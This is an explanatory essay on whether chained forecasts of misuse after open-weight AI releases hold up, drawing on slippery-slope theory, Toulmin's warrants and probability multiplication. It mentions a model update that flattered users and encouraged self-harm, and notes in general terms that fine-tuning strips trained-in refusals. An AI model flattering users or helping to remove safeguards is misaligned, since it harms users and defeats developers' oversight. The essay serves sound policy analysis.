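# Multiplying the steps: how strong are chained forecasts of misuse after an open-weight AI release?

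## What is a step-by-step argument about releasing model weights?

A step-by-step argument about releasing model weights starts with a developer publishing an AI model's weights and follows a sequence of events to some outcome, usually a disaster. Typically, someone removes the model's safeguards, a person with bad intent gets real help from it, an attack succeeds, and many people suffer. People make such arguments to persuade developers to keep a model's weights private, or governments to require them to.

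### Weights and open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers, also called parameters, that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission.

An open-weight release puts a model's weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish this from full open source because an open-weight release leaves out the training data and the process that produced the model.

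Users reach a closed model through an app or a programming interface, and it runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, look for patterns of abuse and shut down accounts. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy. Running a copy also has benefits that a closed service rarely offers. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a researcher can examine the model's inner workings. Amazon (2026) cited customers' wish for this sort of control when it published the weights of Ergo, a model for software development and office work, on December 1, 2026.

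A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can take down its own download page, which makes a model harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

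Both sides of the political dispute over open weights accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), they were prompted by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American systems. Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Anthropic, which develops closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He nevertheless opposes a ban, and wants mandatory safety tests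 for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on October 23, 2026, and the 2.8 trillion weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it behind only one closed model at the time, and that no open-weight model had ever come so near the top. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills. Hedlin (2026) cites this estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, which argues for safer American open models. If that gap holds, a hacking skill that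 a company keeps behind its own filters will be available in a downloadable model within about seven months.

### The misuse chain

A misuse chain is the sequence of events that must all happen for a release to end in a given harm, and each event in it is a link. For a deliberate attack there are six:

1. The released weights contain a hazardous capability.
2. Someone removes the safeguards.
3. A person who intends harm uses the model.
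4. The model gives that person help they could not otherwise get.
5. The attack succeeds despite defences.
6. The harm is large.

The chain starts after the release, because the release is the decision in dispute. The chain covers only intentional harm, so it leaves out accidents, such as the harm a company may cause if it weakens a model's safety training by mistake while adapting the model to its own business.

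Developers have some control over whether the weights contain a hazardous capability. Moonshot said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's own figures from a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so even with the material removed, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

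Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs their own copy can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. A user can undo these with fine-tuning, which means a little further training on new examples, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned for this purpose. Tse and colleagues point out that once a capable team has removed a model's refusals and posted the result, people with no expertise can download and run it.

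The same person or group must then have both the intent and the means to misuse the model. At one byte each, the weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer, so an attacker would have to own or rent a cluster of specialised chips. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors are the main concern for misuse of the very largest open models. Many more people can use smaller models, some of which run on a personal device, but these models can do less.

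The fourth link is easy to overlook. If a model explains how to do something dangerous, but the person asking could have found the same explanation in a library or got it from a model published last year, the release has made little difference, even if the answer is alarming.

The signatories of the industry letter and Amodei disagree most openly about defences. The signatories argue that people who protect computer systems need models as good as the attackers', and that open weights let many teams find and repair flaws. Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders in general and worries about biology in particular, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. Both claims could be true, since one is mostly about software and the other about disease. The fifth link can therefore be quite different in a chain for a cyberattack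 and a chain for a pandemic, even when both start from the same release.

For the same reason, anyone making the argument has to state the last step, the size of the harm, at the outset. Defacing a website and shutting down a hospital network for a month both count as successful attacks. Someone who uses evidence about the first kind of attack to draw a conclusion about the second has switched to a different argument partway through.

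### Slippery slopes and the fallacy

Critics often call an argument with this many steps a slippery slope. A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step on the ground that it will lead, through further steps, to a bad outcome. *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, divides the argument into four parts: an action seems permissible in itself; it will probably lead, through a series of small and similar steps, to certain circumstances; those circumstances are immoral; and so the action is probably immoral too. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second part. LaFollette complains that people who use the argument tend to drop the word "probably" from their conclusion.

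In a slippery slope fallacy, the arguer has not shown that the first step is likely to lead to the outcome. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a university textbook chapter, gives the example of a shower. It is reasonable to infer that you will get wet if you take a shower, but fallacious to infer that you will slip and break your head. Such an injury is possible, but the argument presents it as certain.

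Two of LaFollette's examples show how arguments of nearly identical form can differ in strength. A counsellor tells a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink at an office party, because one will lead to another. A busybody tells devoted parents not to go out to dinner, because one indulgence will lead to another until they mortgage their children's education to pay for a cruise. The counsellor's advice is good because it rests on evidence from the man's history, including what a single drink has done to him before. The busybody's is absurd because nobody has any reason to think that going out to dinner leads parents to ruin their children.

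An argument can therefore commit the slippery slope fallacy and still have a true conclusion. If someone says only "release this model and terrorists will use it", a critic who replies "slippery slope" is right that the speaker has given no reason to believe the claim, but that reply isn't evidence that the claim is false.

LaFollette would probably not count the misuse chain as a slippery slope. On his account, the steps of a true slope resemble one another, each slightly worse than the last, as when a small lie makes a bigger lie easier. He contrasts this with setting off explosives on a mountain above a village, which causes an avalanche that kills the villagers. He accepts another scholar's description of such a sequence as more like a cliff than a slope. The steps of a misuse chain also differ in kind, since removing a safeguard is a different sort of event from defeating a hospital's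 defences. But the avalanche comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because an avalanche needs no further human choices once the explosives go off. Several people may or may not act between a release and an attack, and defenders may stop them.

The wider definition given above covers both patterns, so a more useful distinction is between causal slopes, in which one event causes the next, and precedent slopes, in which one decision makes the next harder to refuse. The misuse chain is causal because a stripped model gives an attacker real help, and that help makes the attack more likely to succeed. The chain doesn't require anyone to reason that, having allowed one step, they must in fairness allow the next.

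A familiar example of a precedent slope comes from debates about free speech. Some people who detest Nazi speech oppose banning it because they fear that banning one hateful opinion will make it easier for a legislature to ban the next opinion that a majority dislikes. Many warnings about regulating AI also rely on precedent. The concern is that once a government requires a licence to publish the most powerful models, it will have no principled reason to exempt slightly less powerful ones, and eventually hobbyists and universities will need licences too.

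Some warnings about regulation don't fit the pattern neatly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that rules made in the name of safety could concentrate power in a few hands and roll back gains of the Enlightenment. Much of that warning is a causal prediction about who controls a technology when the law limits access to it.

Causal and precedent slopes call for different evidence. A causal slope depends on how events work, such as whether stripped models keep their abilities or how often defences hold. A precedent slope depends on whether the people who decide tend to treat a new case like the last one or can draw a line between them. Precedent is hard to establish even in hindsight. Fallacy Files' *Slippery Slope* discusses a ban on cigarette machines that came before a ban on smoking in public places. The order of the two laws does not show that the first helped to bring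 about the second, because a growing dislike of smoking could have produced both.

### Conditional probability and independence

Most people who argue from a misuse chain think each link is likely enough to worry about but not certain, so the argument needs some terms from probability.

The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that some other event has happened. For example, a traveller might miss her connecting flight on 5% of all her trips, but on 60% of the trips when her first flight lands an hour late. The 60% is a conditional probability, which mathematicians write as P(missed connection | late arrival) and read as "the probability of a missed connection given a late arrival". Both figures are correct, but if she has just landed an hour late, she should use the 60%.

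The probability for each link after the first assumes that the earlier links have already happened. For the fifth link, for example, it is the chance of success for an attacker who already has a capable model without safeguards and has got help from it that was not available elsewhere. That chance could be much higher than the success rate for all attacks, or about the same if the help was with a part of the job that was never the obstacle.

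Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A coin landing heads this evening does not change the chance of rain tomorrow. The traveller's two flights are not independent. Whether two steps in a misuse chain are independent depends on facts about attackers, models and defences, and cannot be determined from the form of the argument.

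Evaluating a misuse chain therefore means asking whether evidence supports each step, given the steps before it, and how likely all the steps are together. The whole chain may be unlikely even if each step is likely.

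## What must be shown for each step?

Anyone who claims that one step in a misuse chain will lead to the next needs a warrant, a reason that justifies inferring the second step from the first. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) describes how people justify a claim when someone challenges it.

### Toulmin's model

Toulmin's usual example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) retells it as a series of questions. When a challenger asks what the claim is based on, the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is her data. When the challenger asks how that supports the claim, she answers that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. This rule is the warrant, and the word "generally" is its qualifier. The rule has exceptions, which Toulmin calls the rebuttal.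 For example, Harry might have changed his nationality, or he might have no British parent. If the challenger doubts the rule itself, the speaker can cite the British Nationality Acts, which are the backing.

A warrant in this sense is a general rule, so the one about Harry also covers everyone else born in Bermuda. Hitchcock suggests it must be general because the speaker has to be able to justify it without relying on Harry's case. The same holds for predictions about AI. Someone who says that criminals will misuse a new model because it is the kind of model criminals misuse has only repeated the claim, unless experience with other models supports the rule.

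The removal of safeguards is a good link to try this on. Suppose a developer is about to publish a text model that refuses dangerous requests because of its training. The argument then looks like this:

- Claim: someone will make a version that no longer refuses.
- Data: anyone will be able to download the weights, and the refusals come from training alone.
- Warrant: when a developer publishes a capable text model of this kind, someone fine-tunes the refusals away.
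- Qualifier: very probably.
- Backing: the thousands of stripped models that Casper and colleagues report.
- Rebuttal: unless the model is too large for anyone interested to fine-tune, or the developer has found a kind of training that further training cannot undo.

The evidence for this step is good but incomplete. A count of models stripped of their safeguards shows that people often remove them, but to justify "very probably" we would also want to know how many capable models nobody has stripped.

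More than one warrant could support the same claim. Toulmin's rule about Bermuda covers people born there. A rule covering every creature born there would also make Harry British, but no law supports it. Similarly, "whoever has a model's weights can undo any safeguard" would support the claim about refusals, but it goes far beyond the evidence. According to Hitchcock, we should ask whether any warrant that would justify the step is established. That can be hard to answer for a model much larger than its predecessors, because the record of smaller models may not apply to it.

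Hitchcock tried to tell data and warrants apart in 50 arguments he drew at random from books in a university library, and had difficulty with only one. This result counts against the objection, made by some argumentation theorists, that nobody can tell the two apart in practice.

The distinction helps most with the fourth link, the claim that a model gives an attacker help they could not otherwise get. People who argue for this link often show that a stripped model will answer an alarming question, such as one about growing a pathogen. That answer is data, and the warrant would be a rule such as "people who can ask a model these questions get further than people who have only books and a search engine". More such answers would add to the data but would not back the rule, because they don't compare people who have the model with people who lack it.

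### Walton's scheme and critical questions

Toulmin's model applies to all arguments. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) gives a form specific to slippery slopes, with six premises. Someone is considering an action. That action would lead to a second, then a third, and so on. The sequence includes a grey zone whose edges nobody can locate. The person can stop at any time before some point in that zone. After that point they cannot stop. The sequence ends in catastrophe. The conclusion is that the person should not take the first action.

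Walton's example is a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin. She could stop at first, but she would become addicted at some point that she can't identify in advance. Walton uses the term "drivers" for the forces that push her along, which are pleasure early on and the pain of withdrawal later.

A misuse chain does not fit this form because it has no grey zone. The developer loses control of the weights at a known moment, when it publishes them, and other people take the later steps. On Walton's account this makes the misuse chain an ordinary argument from negative consequences, the kind people use when they read the side effects on a medicine bottle. In *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Mayo requires a slippery slope to run through a series of future decisions, as some principle or capacity for good judgement gradually decays. This would also exclude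 many chains of harm. He says, for example, that warning against drunk driving because it may cause a crash and then an injury is not a slippery slope argument.

Scholars disagree about what counts as a slippery slope argument. The legal scholar Eric Lode argued in 1999 that slippery slope arguments are a family of related arguments with no single distinctive form. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, finds that the field still has no agreed definition. It would therefore be a mistake to accept or reject an argument about open weights because it is called a slippery slope.

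Walton's critical questions are more useful than his definition. These are standard ways to look for gaps in an argument, and each form of argument has its own list. Liga and Palmirani (2020), in *Uncertainty in Argumentation Schemes*, give three for arguments from negative consequences:

1. How likely are the consequences?
2. What evidence supports the claim that they will occur, and is it enough?
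3. Should we also take opposite consequences into account, such as good ones?

They find the first two partly redundant, but note that the second puts a burden of proof on the arguer. A person can claim a probability of 70% with no evidence, or have excellent evidence that a probability is small.

The main critical question for a slippery slope argument is whether the grey zone contains a bright line, meaning a clear rule at which people can stop. Laws often set such a line. For open weights, the line has to come before publication. For instance, a developer could decide not to publish any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill.

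Liga and Palmirani also propose a separate question for every premise. They word several of these as "what elements indicate" that something may happen, because a direct question about the future may get only an arbitrary prediction. In a misuse chain, for example, an expert can say whether a hospital has tested its backups, even though nobody can say today whether its defences will hold against an attack next year.

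Many arguments are too short to test with these questions. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, which can prevent some inherited diseases. Opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks this reply is basically correct, because the opponents had given only the beginning and end of a sequence. He calls such arguments compressed. "Release this model and terrorists will use it" is compressed in the same way, and a defender of the argument would expand it by writing out the six links.

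Walton rejects the complaint that slippery slope arguments are speculation, since people rely on predictions about consequences all the time. But he also says that these arguments need a great deal of support because they concern events so far ahead, and that much of that support has to be evidence about the particular case.

### A separate argument for every link

In his textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, the philosopher T. Edward Damer writes that "every causal claim requires a separate argument." He dislikes the image of a slope because it suggests that one event slides into the next by itself. In his view, the slipping happens only in the mind of an arguer who explains one event and thinks this also explains the events that follow.

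Careful laboratory work might show that a little fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, but that isn't evidence about whether a bank can detect an intruder. A reader may still be more willing to believe a weak paragraph on banks after reading twenty convincing pages on refusals.

Damer's rule allows one piece of evidence to support several links. If the police found that a gang had used a stripped model to break into a company, the case would be evidence about use, help and success. But the investigators would still have to argue each point separately, because the gang might have got in just as easily without the model.

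*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) identifies three components in every slippery slope argument: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later one that clearly isn't, and a mechanism by which the first makes the second more likely. One example is a price ceiling on milk that leads to price controls on cows. This sounds silly on its own, but the mechanism makes it easier to believe. A controlled retail price encourages suppliers to produce less, and consumers unhappy with the result vote to control the prices that suppliers pay.

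A mechanism also helps to answer what Rizzo and Whitman call the automaton objection, that an argument treats future decision-makers as machines if it doesn't explain why they wouldn't refuse to make such a bad decision when the time comes. They set purely causal arguments aside, so they do not discuss cases like the misuse chain, but the objection is worth applying to it. It has little force against the claim that attackers will attack, because they want the result, but much more against the fifth link if the arguer assumes that defenders will do nothing. Software companies repair flaws and hospitals restore systems from backups, so a mechanism for a successful attack has to include what the defenders would do and why it would fail.

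### Raising a probability

Rizzo and Whitman require only that the first decision make the later one more likely, even if the later one remains improbable. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) similarly defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you may like materially increases the probability that other people will make a decision you oppose. The steps can be gradual or sudden and need not resemble one another. LaFollette objects that this definition covers every argument from bad consequences. It does, but someone deciding whether to publish a model has reason to care about all of those consequences.

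The definition changes what a critic of release has to prove. Suppose the chance of a certain attack within a year is 2% if a developer keeps a model's weights private and 3% if it publishes them. The attack is unlikely in both cases, but publication has raised the risk by half. Now suppose the chance is 60% in both cases. The attack is likely, and publication has made no difference to it. In symbols, the critic has to show that

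P(attack | release) − P(attack | no release)

is materially greater than zero, and a high value for the first term alone is not enough. This lowers the probability that the critic must establish, but it also requires an estimate of what would happen without the release, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Volokh's definition puts no number on "materially". One percentage point might be trivial for website vandalism and very serious for a pandemic.

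To estimate such an increase, Volokh says, people must set the metaphor aside and ask how one thing would bring about the other. He describes several ways gun registration might lead to confiscation. Registration could persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, not a right. It could be enough of a nuisance that fewer people buy guns, leaving fewer voters to oppose confiscation. The police could also use the records to decide which houses to search. In his encyclopedia entry, *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh calls this last kind a cost-lowering slope, because the first step makes the second easier. He distinguishes it from slopes that depend on demands for equal treatment, on frustration with a law that people keep breaking, or on a change in attitudes.

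The cost-lowering kind is the closest match for open weights. A stripped model might do work that an attacker would otherwise have to recruit a skilled accomplice to do. If so, evidence about what accomplices cost and how often plots fail for lack of one would be relevant.

Volokh's test still excludes some predictions. In *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, he concludes that accepting same-sex marriage seems unlikely to materially increase the chance that society accepts polygamy.

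A weaker premise also supports a weaker conclusion. Mayo points out that if a policy raises the risk of something bad, it follows only that the policy is objectionable to the extent that the outcome is bad and the policy makes it more likely. Most people who use slippery slope arguments conclude that nobody should adopt the policy at all. Someone who shows that a release raises a risk has shown a drawback, which they still have to weigh against the benefits.

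### Kinds of support

The support for a link can take several forms. From strongest to weakest, they are roughly:

1. Observed frequency: people have recorded how often the step happens in similar cases.
2. Experiment: researchers set up the step, or something like it, and measure the result.
3. Known mechanism: people understand how the step would work but have not measured how often it does.
4. Structured expert judgement: several specialists give probabilities and reasons under a fixed procedure, and someone combines their answers.
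5. Bare plausibility: nobody can think of a reason why the step couldn't happen.

In LaFollette's example of observed frequency, someone proposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour, and an opponent could use what happened when the limit rose from 55 to 65 to predict more deaths. Estimating a frequency requires counting the cases in which the step did not happen as well as those in which it did. Volokh notes that creating a police department may lead to arming it, then to officers willing to shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state, and that all of this has happened in some places. Those cases show that the sequence is possible, but not how often police departments lead to police states.

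The order is only a rough guide. An experiment on the model in question may be stronger evidence than a long record of weaker models. Knowing the mechanism can be nearly conclusive on its own, as when someone drops a vase onto concrete, but it rarely is when the outcome depends on what several people choose.

The best support usually available differs from link to link:

| Link | Best support usually available | What it leaves open |
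|---|---|---|
| The weights contain a hazardous capability | Experiment: testers give the model dangerous tasks or safe substitutes | Whether the tasks resemble a real attack |
| Someone removes the safeguards | Observed frequency: stripped versions of earlier models | Whether the record applies to much larger models |
| A person who intends harm uses the model | Observed frequency for fraud and hacking; expert judgement for mass killing | How many would-be attackers nobody has noticed |
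| The model gives help unavailable elsewhere | Experiment: researchers compare people with and without the model | Whether volunteers perform like determined attackers |
| The attack succeeds despite defences | Observed frequency for common cyberattacks; mechanism and expert judgement for pandemics | How many failed attempts nobody recorded |
| The harm is large | Observed frequency from past outages and epidemics; mechanism for anything larger | Whether a new event would resemble past ones |

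The evidence is strongest for the early steps in the chain, where researchers can study the model itself, and weaker for steps whose outcome depends on attackers and defenders. It is also stronger for hacking than for biology, because testers can let a model attack a copy of real software on an isolated computer but can't ethically release a virus to see whether it spreads.

LaFollette doubts that arguing by steps adds anything. He says people with good evidence should just present it, and that a slippery slope argument can't replace evidence they lack. His advice works for speed limits, where records cover the whole path from the new limit to the deaths. Nobody has such records for a pandemic that begins with an open-weight model. To estimate its probability, people have to divide the path into steps for which some evidence exists. Dividing the path shows them where to look for evidence,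 though it isn't evidence itself.

### "Demonstrably likely" as a standard

One way to avoid the slippery slope fallacy is to require that every link in a misuse chain be shown to be likely. This rules out stories that are only vivid. LaFollette invents two absurd ones, in which nuclear power leads to the moral collapse of the country and educating the poor leads to a nuclear meltdown. Both outcomes would be terrible, but that is no reason to think these causes would produce them. Similarly, describing the laboratory in detail or putting the death toll in the millions does not make it more probable that an attacker will use a model to make a virus.

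Applied strictly, however, the standard can be impossible to meet until after the harm. The most convincing proof that a published model can help someone start a pandemic would be a pandemic that someone had started with its help. That proof might influence the next release, but it would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

The phrase also combines a requirement about evidence ("demonstrably") with one about probability ("likely"), and the two are better kept apart. An insurer may have excellent evidence that a certain kind of house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year. A fire is then demonstrably unlikely, but the owner still has good reason to buy insurance.

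A warrant can therefore support a range or an upper bound instead of a high probability. In Toulmin's model, this changes the qualifier from "generally" to "in between 2% and 10% of cases". Tests in which everyone fails can supply an upper bound. Suppose 20 teams use a model to attempt a harmless task that is about as hard as one stage of an attack, and none succeeds. If each team independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 14%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true figure is below 14%, but they cannot say that it is zero. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

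The bound holds only for teams and models like the ones in the test. A more skilled group, or a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, would be an exception, which Toulmin calls a rebuttal. Experts' ranges also need backing, such as a record of how their earlier forecasts turned out. An expert may honestly give a range of 0% to 100%, but that range doesn't justify moving from one step to the next.

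Someone who opposes a release needs evidence that the probability is above some figure, or that the release raises it. An upper bound such as "below 14%" is not enough, because it is compatible with no risk at all. Someone who defends the release by arguing that the risk is small does need an upper bound, and "nobody has shown that this is likely" does not provide one.

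## Is it enough that every step is 90% likely?

No. If ten independent steps are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Someone can therefore have good evidence that every step in a misuse chain is likely and still be wrong to predict the harm at the end of it.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose three steps lead from a release to some harm, and each step happens in 90% of the cases that reach it. Out of 1,000 releases, about 900 get past the first step, 810 get past the second, and 729 get past the third. The chance of all three steps is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For *n* steps, it is 0.9ⁿ.

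The table gives the chance that a whole chain happens if its steps are independent.

| Number of links | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 7 | 21% | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The misuse chain has six steps. If each is 90% likely, the whole chain is 53% likely, and a seventh step at 90% would lower that to 48%. If each step is only "likely" in the ordinary sense, say 60%, the six-step chain is less than 5% likely.

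In a LibreTexts textbook chapter, *Slippery Slope Fallacy*, the philosopher Bradley Dowden describes a chain in which A leads to B, B to C, and C to D, each with a probability of 80%. He asks whether A is likely to lead to D and answers "No, not at all", because the chance is only about 50%. The exact figure is 51.2%, so D is slightly more likely than not, but most people who hear "80%" three times would probably expect a higher number.

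For a chain of *n* equally likely links to have a total probability *T*, each link needs a probability of *T* to the power 1/*n*. Ten links need about 93.3% each to give an even chance overall, and about 99% each to give a 90% chance. Six links need about 89% each for an even chance and 98% each for a 90% chance.

To be fairly confident that a step is at least 93.3% likely, researchers would need to see it happen about 44 times in a row. Few steps in a misuse chain have a record like that, and steps that depend on rare attacks certainly don't.

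Small errors in the estimates also compound. A chain of ten steps has a 60% chance of being completed if each step is 95% likely, 35% if each is 90% likely, and 11% if each is 80% likely. It is hard to tell from evidence whether a step is 90% or 95% likely, yet over ten steps that difference determines whether the harm is more likely than not. Estimating 95% when the true probability is 90% overstates the probability of one step by a factor of about 1.06, and the probability of completing all ten by a factor of about 1.7.

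Small errors in the estimates for each step compound when they are all in the same direction. If five of the ten steps were really 95% likely and the other five 85%, the chance of all ten happening would be 34%, almost the same as the 35% for ten steps at 90%. A forecaster who is slightly overconfident about every step will therefore be further off than one who is too high on some steps and too low on others.

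### The weakest link

According to the proverb, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote more carefully in *Of Reasoning* (1785) that the evidence for the conclusion of a chain of reasoning "can be no greater than that of the weakest link". It can be much weaker, because if a chain has ten links and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 35%.

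Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed, exploding on the launch pad or coming down too early in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, called in as a consultant, worked out that if a system needs every part to work, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. A missile with 1,000 essential parts, each 99.9% reliable, would work only 37% of the time. Lecture slides from Monash University connect Lusser's rule with the V-2 instead, and describe it as replacing a "weak link" model that did not work.

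A chain of steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. A critic who shows that one step has a probability of at most 2% has therefore shown that the whole chain does too, without having to estimate the other steps.

The weakest link is also where better evidence can change the total most. Suppose a misuse chain has six links, all at 90% except the fourth, that the model gives help the attacker could not get elsewhere, which is at 10%. The total is about 5.9%. If new evidence raised the figure for removing safeguards from 90% to 99%, the total would rise only to about 6.5%. If it instead raised the fourth link from 10% to 20%, the total would double to about 11.8%.

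### Choosing the number of steps

The misuse chain has six steps partly for convenience. An analyst could treat the removal of safeguards as one step or as three: someone tries to fine-tune the refusals away, the attempt works, and the model keeps its dangerous abilities.

Splitting a step into parts doesn't change the total if the parts are given the right probabilities. If 90% is right for the whole step, the probabilities of its three parts must multiply to about 90%. They could be 96.5% each, or 99%, 98% and 93%.

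When an analyst splits a step into three parts, giving each part the same 90% out of habit is a mistake, and it lowers the step's probability to 73%. Doing this to all six steps would produce 18 and reduce the total from 53% to 15%, although nobody had learned anything new about models or attackers. This is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an outcome look improbable by dividing it into many stages. An opponent of release could just as easily do the opposite by merging the six steps into two, calling each 90% likely, and arriving at 81%.

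Splitting a step into parts should sometimes change its overall probability. While listing the parts, an analyst might realise that hardly anyone has the computing power to fine-tune a model with trillions of parameters. In that case, the original 90% was too high, and the analyst should say so and lower it. The analyst can check the estimates by multiplying the probabilities of the parts and comparing the result with the figure for the whole step. If they differ, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

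### How people judge a series of events

Most people don't multiply the steps when they judge a chain, and they usually overestimate its probability. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People judged the series as if its probability were closer to that of the individual events than it was.

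*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes bets of this kind. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from an available number, here 90%, and adjust it too little.

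People underestimate the chance of events that need only one success. Most participants preferred the single draw (a 50% chance) to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). So someone who overestimates the chance that one long chain succeeds may also underestimate the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

Splitting an event into parts can make it seem more likely, even when its overall probability stays the same. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) cites a 1969 experiment in which people were much keener to bet on four events that all had to happen than on a single event with the same overall chance. For example, four independent events that are each 80% likely have about a 41% chance of all happening.

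In his own study, Fischhoff showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner alone, but only 22.3% of people kept to this limit in all 12 sets. Three spinners that are each half black have the same overall chance, 12.5%, as spinners that are 25%, 59% and 84% black. Yet with the overall chance held equal, even people who broke the limit no more than twice gave estimates that were, on average, about twice as high when the three spinners were equal as when they were most uneven.

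People can overestimate the chance that several events will all happen even when they have experience with each event separately. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students learned the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching repeated samples, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes. Their estimates were 17 or 18 percentage points too high on average, and more practice did not reduce the error.

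For most of the students, a weighted average of the two probabilities predicted their answers better than multiplication did. Anyone who averages will think that a chain of steps, each 90% likely, is 90% likely as a whole, however many steps it has. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids that showed the separate probabilities, and the overestimates shrank, which is a good reason to write a probability beside every step.

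### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction is a statement that two or more things are all true, and it can't be more probable than any one of them. Judging it to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known test, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

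People trained in statistics made the error less often. When Tversky and Kahneman had people rate each statement on a nine-point scale, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of a new group of undergraduates. Knowing the subject did not help much. When practising doctors ranked possible symptoms for patients with a given illness by likelihood, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one above the rare symptom alone.

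One objection is that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* replies that the effect also appears when different people judge each statement, so nobody can compare the two.

Tversky and Kahneman used this design with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, averaging 0.47%. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate because it gave a reason for the break, although relations could also have broken down for other reasons.

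The added event in that experiment was a possible cause of the outcome, and a misuse chain consists almost entirely of causes. A detailed story in which someone strips a model's safeguards, gets help from it and releases a virus may seem more probable than the claim alone that a pandemic will follow the model's release, even though each added detail can only lower the probability. Writing out the links may therefore make the critic's argument more persuasive than it should be, unless someone gives each link a probability and multiplies them.

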